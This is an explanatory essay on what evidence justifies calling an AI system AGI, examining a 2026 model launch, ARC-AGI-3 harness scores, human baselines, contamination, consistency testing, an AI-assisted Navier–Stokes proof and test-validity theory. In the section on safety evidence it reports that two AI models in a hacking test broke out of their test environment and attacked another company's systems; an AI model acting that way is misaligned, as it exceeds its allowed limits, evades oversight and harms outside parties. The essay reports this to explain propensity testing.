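# What evidence it takes to call an AI system AGI and to predict what follows

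## The chain of inferences from a milestone to its consequences

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ, so anyone who uses the term has to say which one they mean. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser traces the term to a small community of researchers who kept working on thinking machines through the 1990s, when the wider field had little patience for the idea. By 2026 the heads of large companies were applying the term to products on sale. They usually do so in response to a milestone, meaning a specific, datable achievement by an AI system, such as a test score or the proof of an open problem. People conclude from the milestone that AGI is near or here, and then that great consequences will follow from AGI.

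### What Brockman and Huang said

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", which Fried (2026) quotes in the headline of *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. His other remarks were more guarded. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. He guessed that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) cites the Washington Post as reporting that he also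 said "I think we're there" and that he would leave readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified as AGI.

When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, its president, Greg Brockman, answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the report of this exchange. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it.

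On September 6, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on X and wrote, without qualification, "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of the company that built the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. His financial interest is a good reason to look for evidence elsewhere, but it doesn't settle whether he was right. Within hours, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

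The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that neither man's statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Next Web, however, credits Brockman with OpenAI's own definition, "systems generally smarter than humans", though none of the remarks quoted above contains that wording. OpenAI's charter gives another definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a system could meet either one without meeting the other. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attached the charter's version to the same briefing.

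On a podcast in March, Huang had taken AGI to mean the ability to create a $1 billion company, which somebody could at least test, and declared it achieved. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that the September post did not include this test.

### From a score to a changed world

Behind both statements lies an argument that neither man spelled out. In full it has five parts:

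1. A system obtained a certain result.
2. The result shows a capability.
3. The system's capabilities amount to generality.
4. That generality meets a definition of AGI, or brings AGI nearer.
5. Large effects on work, research or safety follow.

An inferential step is a move from a supported claim to a further claim. Its warrant is the evidence and reasoning that are enough to justify it for a stated purpose. Any one of the five steps can be wrong even if the other four are sound, and five sound steps may still not combine into one argument.

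The chain starts with a result, which for most milestones is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. Establishing a score requires a record of which system ran, on which tasks and under what conditions, preferably from someone other than the system's maker. Those conditions include the harness, the software around a model during a test, which sets its memory, its tools and its number of attempts. A reported score can mislead readers who assume a different harness, even if every later step in the chain is sound. For example, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, Astra scored 99.9% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% in the organisers' standard one.

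A capability is what a system can do across a range of cases, not just the ones it was tested on. Inferring a capability from a score requires results on fresh and varied tasks of the same kind, and some reason to think that the tested tasks represent the rest. The inference fails if the score is genuine but the test resembled the training material, so that performance drops on tasks that are a little different. It can also fail on reliability, which is how consistently a system succeeds when a task is repeated or slightly changed. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It managed the job, but he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". Whether this shows that GPT-5.6 can move playlists depends on how much supervision the definition of the capability allows.

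Generality is breadth of capability across different kinds of task, including tasks the system was not prepared for. Showing it takes results from a single system in many different domains, especially those where one would expect it to do badly. Brockman bases his case for the AGI era on generality, specifically on computer use. Software already has an interface made for a general-purpose intelligence, the human user, so an agent that works through screen, keyboard and mouse can in principle do any task that people do on a computer. In an interview with Stratechery, he called this "almost this universal connector".

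That argument supports breadth of access but doesn't establish breadth of competence, since an agent may be able to open every program and still use half of them badly. A system with a jagged profile, very strong in some abilities and weak in others, can have many genuine capabilities without being general. Observers can also credit a system with another system's work. Days after the launch, OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, which the AGI Society relays, a stronger internal model generated the proof and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. Generating the proof is therefore evidence of the internal model's capabilities, not Astra's. High performance also doesn't make up for narrowness. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models,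 which were barely articulate but general.

Calling a general system AGI requires a stated definition with a threshold, and results on everything the definition mentions. If the definition compares machines with people, it also requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans a system is smarter than, at what, in which environments, and with what tools and memory. A very general system can still fall short of AGI by missing one requirement of the chosen definition. OpenAI's charter makes economically valuable work the criterion, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch results lacked one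 of OpenAI's own benchmarks for such work. The weaker conclusion that AGI is nearer needs different evidence, showing what is still missing and whether the same methods can supply it.

The last step requires evidence from outside the laboratory. Claims about work need data on adoption, which is how much people and firms use a technology rather than whether it is available to them, and on what changes when they use it. An excellent system may not have large effects if few people use it. Forlini observes that Anthropic offered a computer-using agent as early as 2024, but that the idea was still not a mainstream part of working on a computer two years later. Claims about research need evidence that AI speeds up the whole process of discovery, including the parts that have to wait for laboratory work or human judgment. Claims about safety need evidence of propensity, which is what a system tends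 to do when it is free to act, rather than what it is able to do. In July 2026, two OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test broke out of the test environment and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A score on the test could not have revealed this propensity to attack an outside company, because the test was designed to measure only whether the models were able to break into systems.

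### Three claims that people run together

"This is AGI", "this is a step toward AGI" and "this will change the world" are separate claims, and one can be true while another is false, but in ordinary conversation people treat them as a single claim.

On launch day, ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, wrote that Astra represented "meaningful progress" toward generalisation, but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. These statements are consistent, because a system can make progress toward a goal and still be a long way from it.

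Large effects do not require AGI either. OpenAI rated Astra as its first model to reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A model with only that skill would fail every proposed definition of AGI but still upend the work of anyone who defends a network. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) calls Astra "proto-AGI" but thinks that such a system can still make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete. OpenAI said that earlier models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, and Siegler thinks that if that kind of research work accelerates, it is arguably far more important than any declaration of AGI.

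The reverse case, AGI without upheaval, follows directly from some definitions. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote that AGI had already arrived, because current language models could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Musser grants that by some older definitions they were right. If so, AGI had been around for about three years when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, and it had not brought economic growth of 5% or 10% a year, the kind of figure Halperin hears from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

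Financial markets offer evidence about this third claim but very little about the first. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Halperin told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things at once. He prefers to watch real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates. Real rates had risen three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added little to them. Investors were therefore not expecting an explosion of growth. They may be wrong, and even if they are right, a system could still meet a modest definition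 of AGI.

Brockman's phrase "the AGI era" is hard to place among the three. Bauschard reads it as a historical claim and compares it to the first smartphone, which began the smartphone era even though it lacked most of the features phones have today. On that reading, Brockman was predicting how people will later describe 2026, and no test score available in September could confirm or refute that prediction.

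### Validity belongs to interpretations of a score

Educational testers faced the same problem decades before AI researchers did. They had scores and wanted to draw conclusions about ability from them, then act on those conclusions. In his 1989 chapter "Validity", the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that what people validate are the inferences they draw from scores and the actions they take on them. He rejected the older view that a test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, which treated validity as a property of the test itself. An arithmetic test that reliably identifies who needs extra lessons may still be a poor guide to who will make a good engineer.

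Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, turned this into a procedure, which he called the argument-based approach. Whoever proposes to interpret or use a score first writes out the whole chain of inferences from the performance to the conclusion, with the assumptions behind each. Evaluators then concentrate on the weakest assumptions. In a driving test, for example, an examiner watches forty minutes of driving and marks it, which assumes that the marking rules are sensible. The licensing authority takes the mark to stand for how the candidate would have done on another day with another examiner. It then infers how the candidate would drive at night and on roads outside the test, and finally grants a licence. Evidence that two examiners agree supports the early inferences but not the one about night driving.

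Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the quality it is said to measure. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2004 that validity is instead a property of the test itself. On their stricter view, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A valid test of AGI would still need a definite attribute to measure, and Johnson's objection to the claims about Astra is that no sufficiently stable definition or construct exists.

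Under Kane's approach, a more ambitious interpretation needs more evidence. Showing that Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 in a particular harness takes little more than the logs. Showing that Astra is good at learning unfamiliar puzzles also takes results on new puzzles and in other harnesses. Showing that Astra is AGI takes all of that plus evidence on everything else in the chosen definition, so even a very high ARC-AGI-3 score is a small part of the case. Brockman's "not unreasonable to feel" is such a weak claim that almost any strong launch would support it. Huang's three words need a great deal of evidence, and without a definition nobody can list what that evidence would be.

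The evidence needed also depends on how the judgment will be used. A head teacher deciding whether to rewrite next year's assignments can act on a rough judgment, because a mistake is easy to reverse. While AGI was still a trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, calling a system AGI had legal consequences for both companies, so a clause that left the question up to the reader would have been inadequate.

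## Establishing what the system did

The record behind a test score has to include the model, the harness, any help people gave, the cost, the number of attempts, any earlier exposure to the tasks, and the people the system was compared with. Announcements often leave some of this out, and changing one of these conditions can move a score by tens of percentage points. ARC-AGI-3 is a good test to examine because ARC Prize publishes the test's scoring formula, its human data, and replays of what the models did.

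### The puzzles and the scoring formula

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then complete a series of levels that build on one another. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

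François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so the score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on how many levels it completes. Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason at any length between moves without losing points. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for each completed level:

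level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25% for that level. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. An AI that beats the baseline can score at most 115%. Later levels count more toward the game's score: level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a game has five levels, and an AI matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, and fails the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%, although it completed four of the five levels. The total score is the average over all games.

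Squaring makes mid-range scores hard to interpret. A system could score 50% by matching the human baseline in half the games and making no progress in the rest, or by completing every game with about 41% more actions than the baseline. Telling whether a system failed to understand half the games or was only somewhat inefficient requires looking at the results for each level or the replays.

### Which people set the human baseline

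ARC Prize recruited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they beat. About ten people tried each game, once and without training, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them beat it. The often repeated claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 is therefore true because of how the games were selected, and it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives counts for the 25 public games, in which players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried one of these games beat it, but only two of the 14 people who tried another did.

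ARC Prize originally set the baseline for each level at the second-best player's action count. It then noticed that luck could decide that figure, since in at least one level an early blind choice could lock a player out of the shortest solution. It switched to the median player and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, which together added about half a percentage point to scores. But the median covers only the people who completed the level. Players who get stuck drop out, so the baseline for late levels comes from a small and fairly skilled group. In the game that only two people finished, the baseline for the last level comes from the one who took more actions.

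A pseudonymous forum commenter, momom2, called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and the AI scores of under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure that would give the result they wanted. The charge has some force, because the human figure was the share of games that at least one person could solve, while the AI scores were a squared measure of efficiency. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a motive to lower the human figure, since its models were doing badly. But even with 48% as the human figure, the gap was very large, since the best model at the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

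The strict baseline makes Astra's later result more impressive. In the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that it plays these games better than ordinary people do on a first try, but weaker evidence about how it compares with the best human players. Astra also cost more than the human testers. Its top-scoring run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses.

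### What 62.7% and 99.9% measure

Both of Astra's scores come from the same model and the same 55 games, but from different harnesses, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed. These preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense a long history into a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

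OpenAI had shown in July how much these features matter. In the official harness at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move, and once the history passed 175,000 characters it lost the oldest moves too. So at each turn it had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. With the two features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

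So 62.7% measures how well Astra plays when it must decide for itself what to write down, using the same interface as its competitors. The 99.9% figure measures how well it plays with the kind of memory that OpenAI provides in its own products. Human testers kept their memories between moves, so 99.9% is the fairer figure to compare with their results. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models from different companies, because otherwise better memory software could be mistaken for a better model. ARC Prize now publishes both, though it still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

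A harness can also contain help with the particular games being tested, which is a more serious problem. Researchers at Duke University built a harness with access to only three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another game the score stayed at 0%. ARC Prize concluded that specially engineered harnesses are a poor way to measure progress toward AGI. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter because it consists of general features that any developer can use.

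Readers can still go wrong by mixing the two. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still far above Sol. The same article reports a finding by Forlini, now in Fortune, that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publication. One was Sol's score on a hacking benchmark, which doubled to 11.5%. The new figure came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI defended such changes as routine in the last hours before a launch and suggested that companies should state what they changed.

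The Standard harness has not been entirely uniform either. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to a revised default prompt that explicitly invites a model to carry context forward, which makes new scores harder to compare with those from March. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize ran OpenAI's models through an older interface without features that Anthropic's already had.

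For later models, ARC Prize's *Results* lists only the best score and leaves out the harness.| Model | 2026 | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Standard |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | 96.4% | not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.7% | not stated |
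| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.1% | not stated |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 100% | not stated |

GPT-6 Astra's two scores are 37 points apart, so nobody can interpret differences of one or two points among the November models without knowing each one's harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testers had time to run Opus 5 at only one effort setting, and The Next Web mentions that the model cleared every level in an Nvidia harness.

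### Whether the system had met the tasks before

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. ARC Prize thinks this happened with the two earlier versions of its benchmark, which present coloured grids to models as numbers. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the numbers to the right colours, although the prompt mentioned neither colours nor the benchmark's name. ARC Prize says the contamination may have been incidental or intentional. It can happen without leaked answers, because a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones.

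For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize therefore published only 25 games and held back 110 with largely different mechanics. It tests frontier models on 55 of the hidden games, the "semi-private" set, which it has to send to the AI companies' servers. The companies must agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some could leak over time.

It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of overfitting. Its paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but its testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's Standard scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, are consistent with the paper's description. Without knowing which set is harder, an outsider can't tell what gap to expect from an uncontaminated model.

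Keeping the test games secret does not stop a developer from training a system on similar ones. Only OpenAI knows whether Astra practised on thousands of games with hidden rules that the company made itself. If it did, it still solved the 55 games, but its success is weaker evidence of how it handles something unfamiliar. An account of any such training, or a log showing that none took place, would settle whether Astra had this practice.

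### One success and repeated success

ARC Prize runs each configuration only once. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with no reasoning. It's odd that a little reasoning did worse than none, and we can't tell from a single run per setting whether this was chance. The Provider Adapter results are easier to trust because all six effort settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, which amounts to a rough replication, although the widely quoted figure was the highest of the six.

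In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) built a benchmark to measure consistency. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The researchers tested 18 models several times on each question.

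The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every try and every variant of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. The highest score on this measure was 92.4%, by a model that *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra. The five models lacked consistency, since they had at least one success in every family of questions when the researchers counted the best of several tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did on text.

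Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models were likely to fail, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail at easy things in general. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year had got it wrong in four tries, and only if the failure would look absurd to a person. The comparison between 97% and 86% is still informative because both figures come from the same questions.

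How much the difference matters depends on how the system is used. Someone who asks a chatbot to count mugs can look at the picture and ask again. An agent that must complete twenty steps, with a 97% chance of success on each and independent errors, will finish without a mistake only 54% of the time. Anyone who claims that a system "can do" a task should therefore report how many attempts it made, how many succeeded, and whether someone selected the best ones to show.

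### What a checked proof leaves open

A mathematical proof seems to avoid most of these difficulties, since it needs to succeed only once and needs no human baseline. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, released on September 8, 2026, gives a proof that the equations of fluid motion in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a breakdown of the smooth solution, within finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they care about, but that statement is far shorter than the proof. The computer check settles whether the proof is correct, regardless of who or what wrote it.

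The Navier–Stokes proof cannot show who did the work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes about 10,000 "autonomous" agents working "under the direction of" OpenAI's mathematicians, which leaves it unclear how independent the agents were. They ran on an unreleased internal model, not on Astra. According to OpenAI's chronology, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company launched the agents on September 1 and had a proof after about 88 hours, which Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify. The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments).

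OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At Astra's public price, those 130 billion tokens would cost about $6.5 million, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. The company had its agents attempt every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, using about 300 billion tokens in all, so a success rate would have to include the failed attempts.

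The amount of human help is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on the same problem, says OpenAI first told him that its researchers had given the model little more than the problem statement. He says he learned during the call that a whole team had worked on the problem, trying several approaches and starting the model on easier problems. Either process could have produced the same Lean file. Determining which account is right would require every prompt with its time and author, a record of who selected the intermediate problems and discarded the failed approaches, and the agents' messages. The proof is evidence about the AI system if the agents chose the route themselves, but about a team of people and machines if mathematicians guided them at the decisive points. A proof by such a team may be just as valuable to mathematics, but it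 supports a different claim about AI.

Originality is even harder to establish. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on the problem for almost a year. They relied heavily on AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex, and put their drafts into Codex. They had a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing a rumour that it later connected with them. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the two proofs differ significantly. But it wrote that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Live Science notes that it is unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex under an enterprise agreement or as an individual consumer, which may determine whether his drafts were available for training.

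An outside auditor with access to the model's training data and the agents' logs could settle much of this by checking when the data ended, searching it for the drafts, and finding where the central idea first appears in the logs. Experts could then compare that idea with dated versions of the pair's manuscript. Even if the audit found no sign that the system had used the pair's work, the rumour would still have to be accounted for. OpenAI says the rumour helped to prompt the attempt, and Willison suspects that knowing an unpublished solution exists may now be enough to set off millions of dollars of AI work to find it first. Mathematicians usually attack an open problem without knowing whether a solution is within reach, but OpenAI had reason to think that this one was.

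## From a test result to a capability

Even a complete record of a test run describes only the tasks in that run. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify expecting a similar error rate on new tasks. The test tasks must be independent of the model, so the developer can't have trained on them. They must be independent random draws from one population of tasks, and there must be enough of them. If a model correctly answers 90% of 1,000 questions that meet these conditions, its rate over the whole population is probably between 88% and 92%. But that population contains only questions of the same kind, and a claim such as "this model can reason about law" covers many other kinds of task.

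### Goodman's riddle

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that past cases alone don't determine how to extend them to new ones. Suppose that every emerald examined before some future time *t* is green. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before *t* if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is then both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, the first one examined after *t* will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. Examining another thousand emeralds before *t* wouldn't help, because each would fit both words.

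The date in the definition of "grue" is not enough to rule the word out, because which words need a date depends on the words one starts with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman's own answer was to prefer "green" because people have used it in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none.

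*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies the riddle to AI. Suppose a model does well on a test of legal questions that come with the relevant text. Its answers fit the descriptions "can reason about law", "can answer legal questions when someone supplies the text" and "recognises patterns in questions from familiar sources" equally well. These descriptions lead to different predictions about how the model would do if a client asked for a memo that required finding the current law, comparing sources and citing them. Ten thousand more questions from the same template would not rule out any of the three.

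The narrow descriptions of a test score are often plausible, unlike the claim that emeralds are grue. Goodman's solution also helps less here, because the successful past predictions that used "can reason about law" were about people. Reynolds gives an example of a broad claim that was wrong. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false content) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

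### Evidence that separates the descriptions

Evaluators need cases where the broad and narrow descriptions lead to different predictions. One way to find them is to list everything the capability is supposed to include and sample from the whole list. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle large numbers. A test of legal reasoning has a similar gap if every question supplies the statute.

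Good coverage doesn't help much if the model has practised every kind of question on the list. A developer can therefore hold back whole families of tasks from training, such as all tax law questions, and use them only for testing. Holding back individual questions is weaker, because the model can learn the template from the rest. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the same problem with coached schoolchildren. If coaching improves both a child's test score and schoolwork, the test may well measure intellectual ability, but if it improves only the score, the test measures that ability poorly. Training on benchmark-like problems is a form of coaching, and performance on the held-back families corresponds to the child's schoolwork.

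Evaluators can also deliberately change features of a task, both those that should matter to someone with the capability and those that shouldn't. GSM8K is a set of primary-school arithmetic word problems on which language models came to score very highly. A pupil who could solve these problems should also be able to solve new ones of the same type, but Bean and colleagues cite a study in which models did significantly worse on newly written ones. They think the models had probably been trained on the original problems.

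How a system reaches its answers is also evidence. Cronbach and Meehl note that a low score on a mathematics test means something different if the pupils kept misreading the questions. With AI models, researchers can read the written reasoning, which is how ARC Prize came to suspect that Gemini had been trained on the test's coloured grids. They can also look for mechanisms inside the network. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that such work has mostly explained narrow behaviour, such as how a model adds numbers or represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody has yet found a mechanism for reasoning in general, so for now internal evidence is more useful for exposing shortcuts than for confirming a broad capability.

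The most demanding evidence for a capability is a correct prediction, made in advance, about different tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates tasks by their demands, such as knowledge or reasoning, and uses a model's results to estimate how much of each demand it can handle. Across 15 language models and 63 tasks, these ability profiles predicted success on individual new questions. They outperformed statistical predictors that ignored the demands, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks. This is good evidence that an ability profile can predict performance beyond the tasks used to build it. However, the models date from early 2025 or before, and profiles have to be checked again for each new generation.

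### How often benchmark makers provide it

Bean and colleagues examined how carefully researchers connect their benchmarks to the capabilities they want to measure. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, cut them to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts answered 21 questions about every benchmark, covering what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers drew from it.

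| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Reused data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

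Nearly every paper had a weakness. Of the definitions researchers gave, 47.8% were of concepts whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". In 12.3% of cases, researchers took all their questions from data that were easy to get. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a fixed, computer-readable format such as JSON, so a model could lose marks for formatting even if its answer was correct.

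These figures describe what researchers did and reported, and a poorly justified benchmark may still measure the right thing. Two experts independently reviewed only 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review's sample stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it can't be used to grade ARC-AGI-3 or the other tests in this year's announcements. Its assessment of GSM8K is still a useful model for judging those tests. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of primary-school mathematics, but they doubt its validity when people use it to test logical reasoning.

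### The same answers, scored under four theories

Turning answers into a measure of capability also requires assumptions about what capability is. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers under several sets of assumptions to see how much the assumptions mattered.

Nearly all AI benchmarks rely, usually without saying so, on classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error:

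observed score = true score + error

The evaluator simply averages the results, and every question counts equally. Item response theory, which many standardised school tests use, also takes account of the questions:

probability of a correct answer = σ(a × ability − b)

Here *b* is the difficulty of the question, *a* is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Under this theory, two models that get the same number of questions right on the same test can have different abilities, because questions that separate test-takers more sharply count for more. A cognitive diagnostic model replaces the single ability with a list of skills, such as the addition and subtraction needed to work out 3 + 4 − 1. A Bayesian network allows one skill to depend on another.

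Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models eight language tasks, with each question in several wordings. Average scores and item response theory ranked the models in largely the same order, so the choice between these methods may not matter to someone who only wants to know which model is best. The choice made more difference to estimates of what a model can do. One of the Qwen models was as accurate at spotting sarcasm as at spotting words from a category, but its estimated ability under item response theory was lower for sarcasm because those questions were easier.

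Larger differences appeared when the evaluators estimated skills. The models did badly at recommending films, a task that Jo and Wilson's list linked to social reasoning, so the cognitive diagnostic model gave them low scores for that skill. The Bayesian network included an extra skill, world knowledge, which could partly explain the poor recommendations. Its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher, although the models' answers were the same. Jo and Wilson chose the skills themselves and present the experiment as a proof of concept. It shows that a chart of a model's skills depends partly on which skills the evaluators include.

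They also question the assumption that errors are random. People make careless slips, and these tend to cancel out over a long test. Language models respond systematically to wording, layout and context, which adds another term:

observed score = true score + effect of wording + error

If one team writes all the questions in one style, the effect of wording may not average to zero. Adding more questions in that style would then make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Testing several wordings of each question helps if they resemble the ones users will write.

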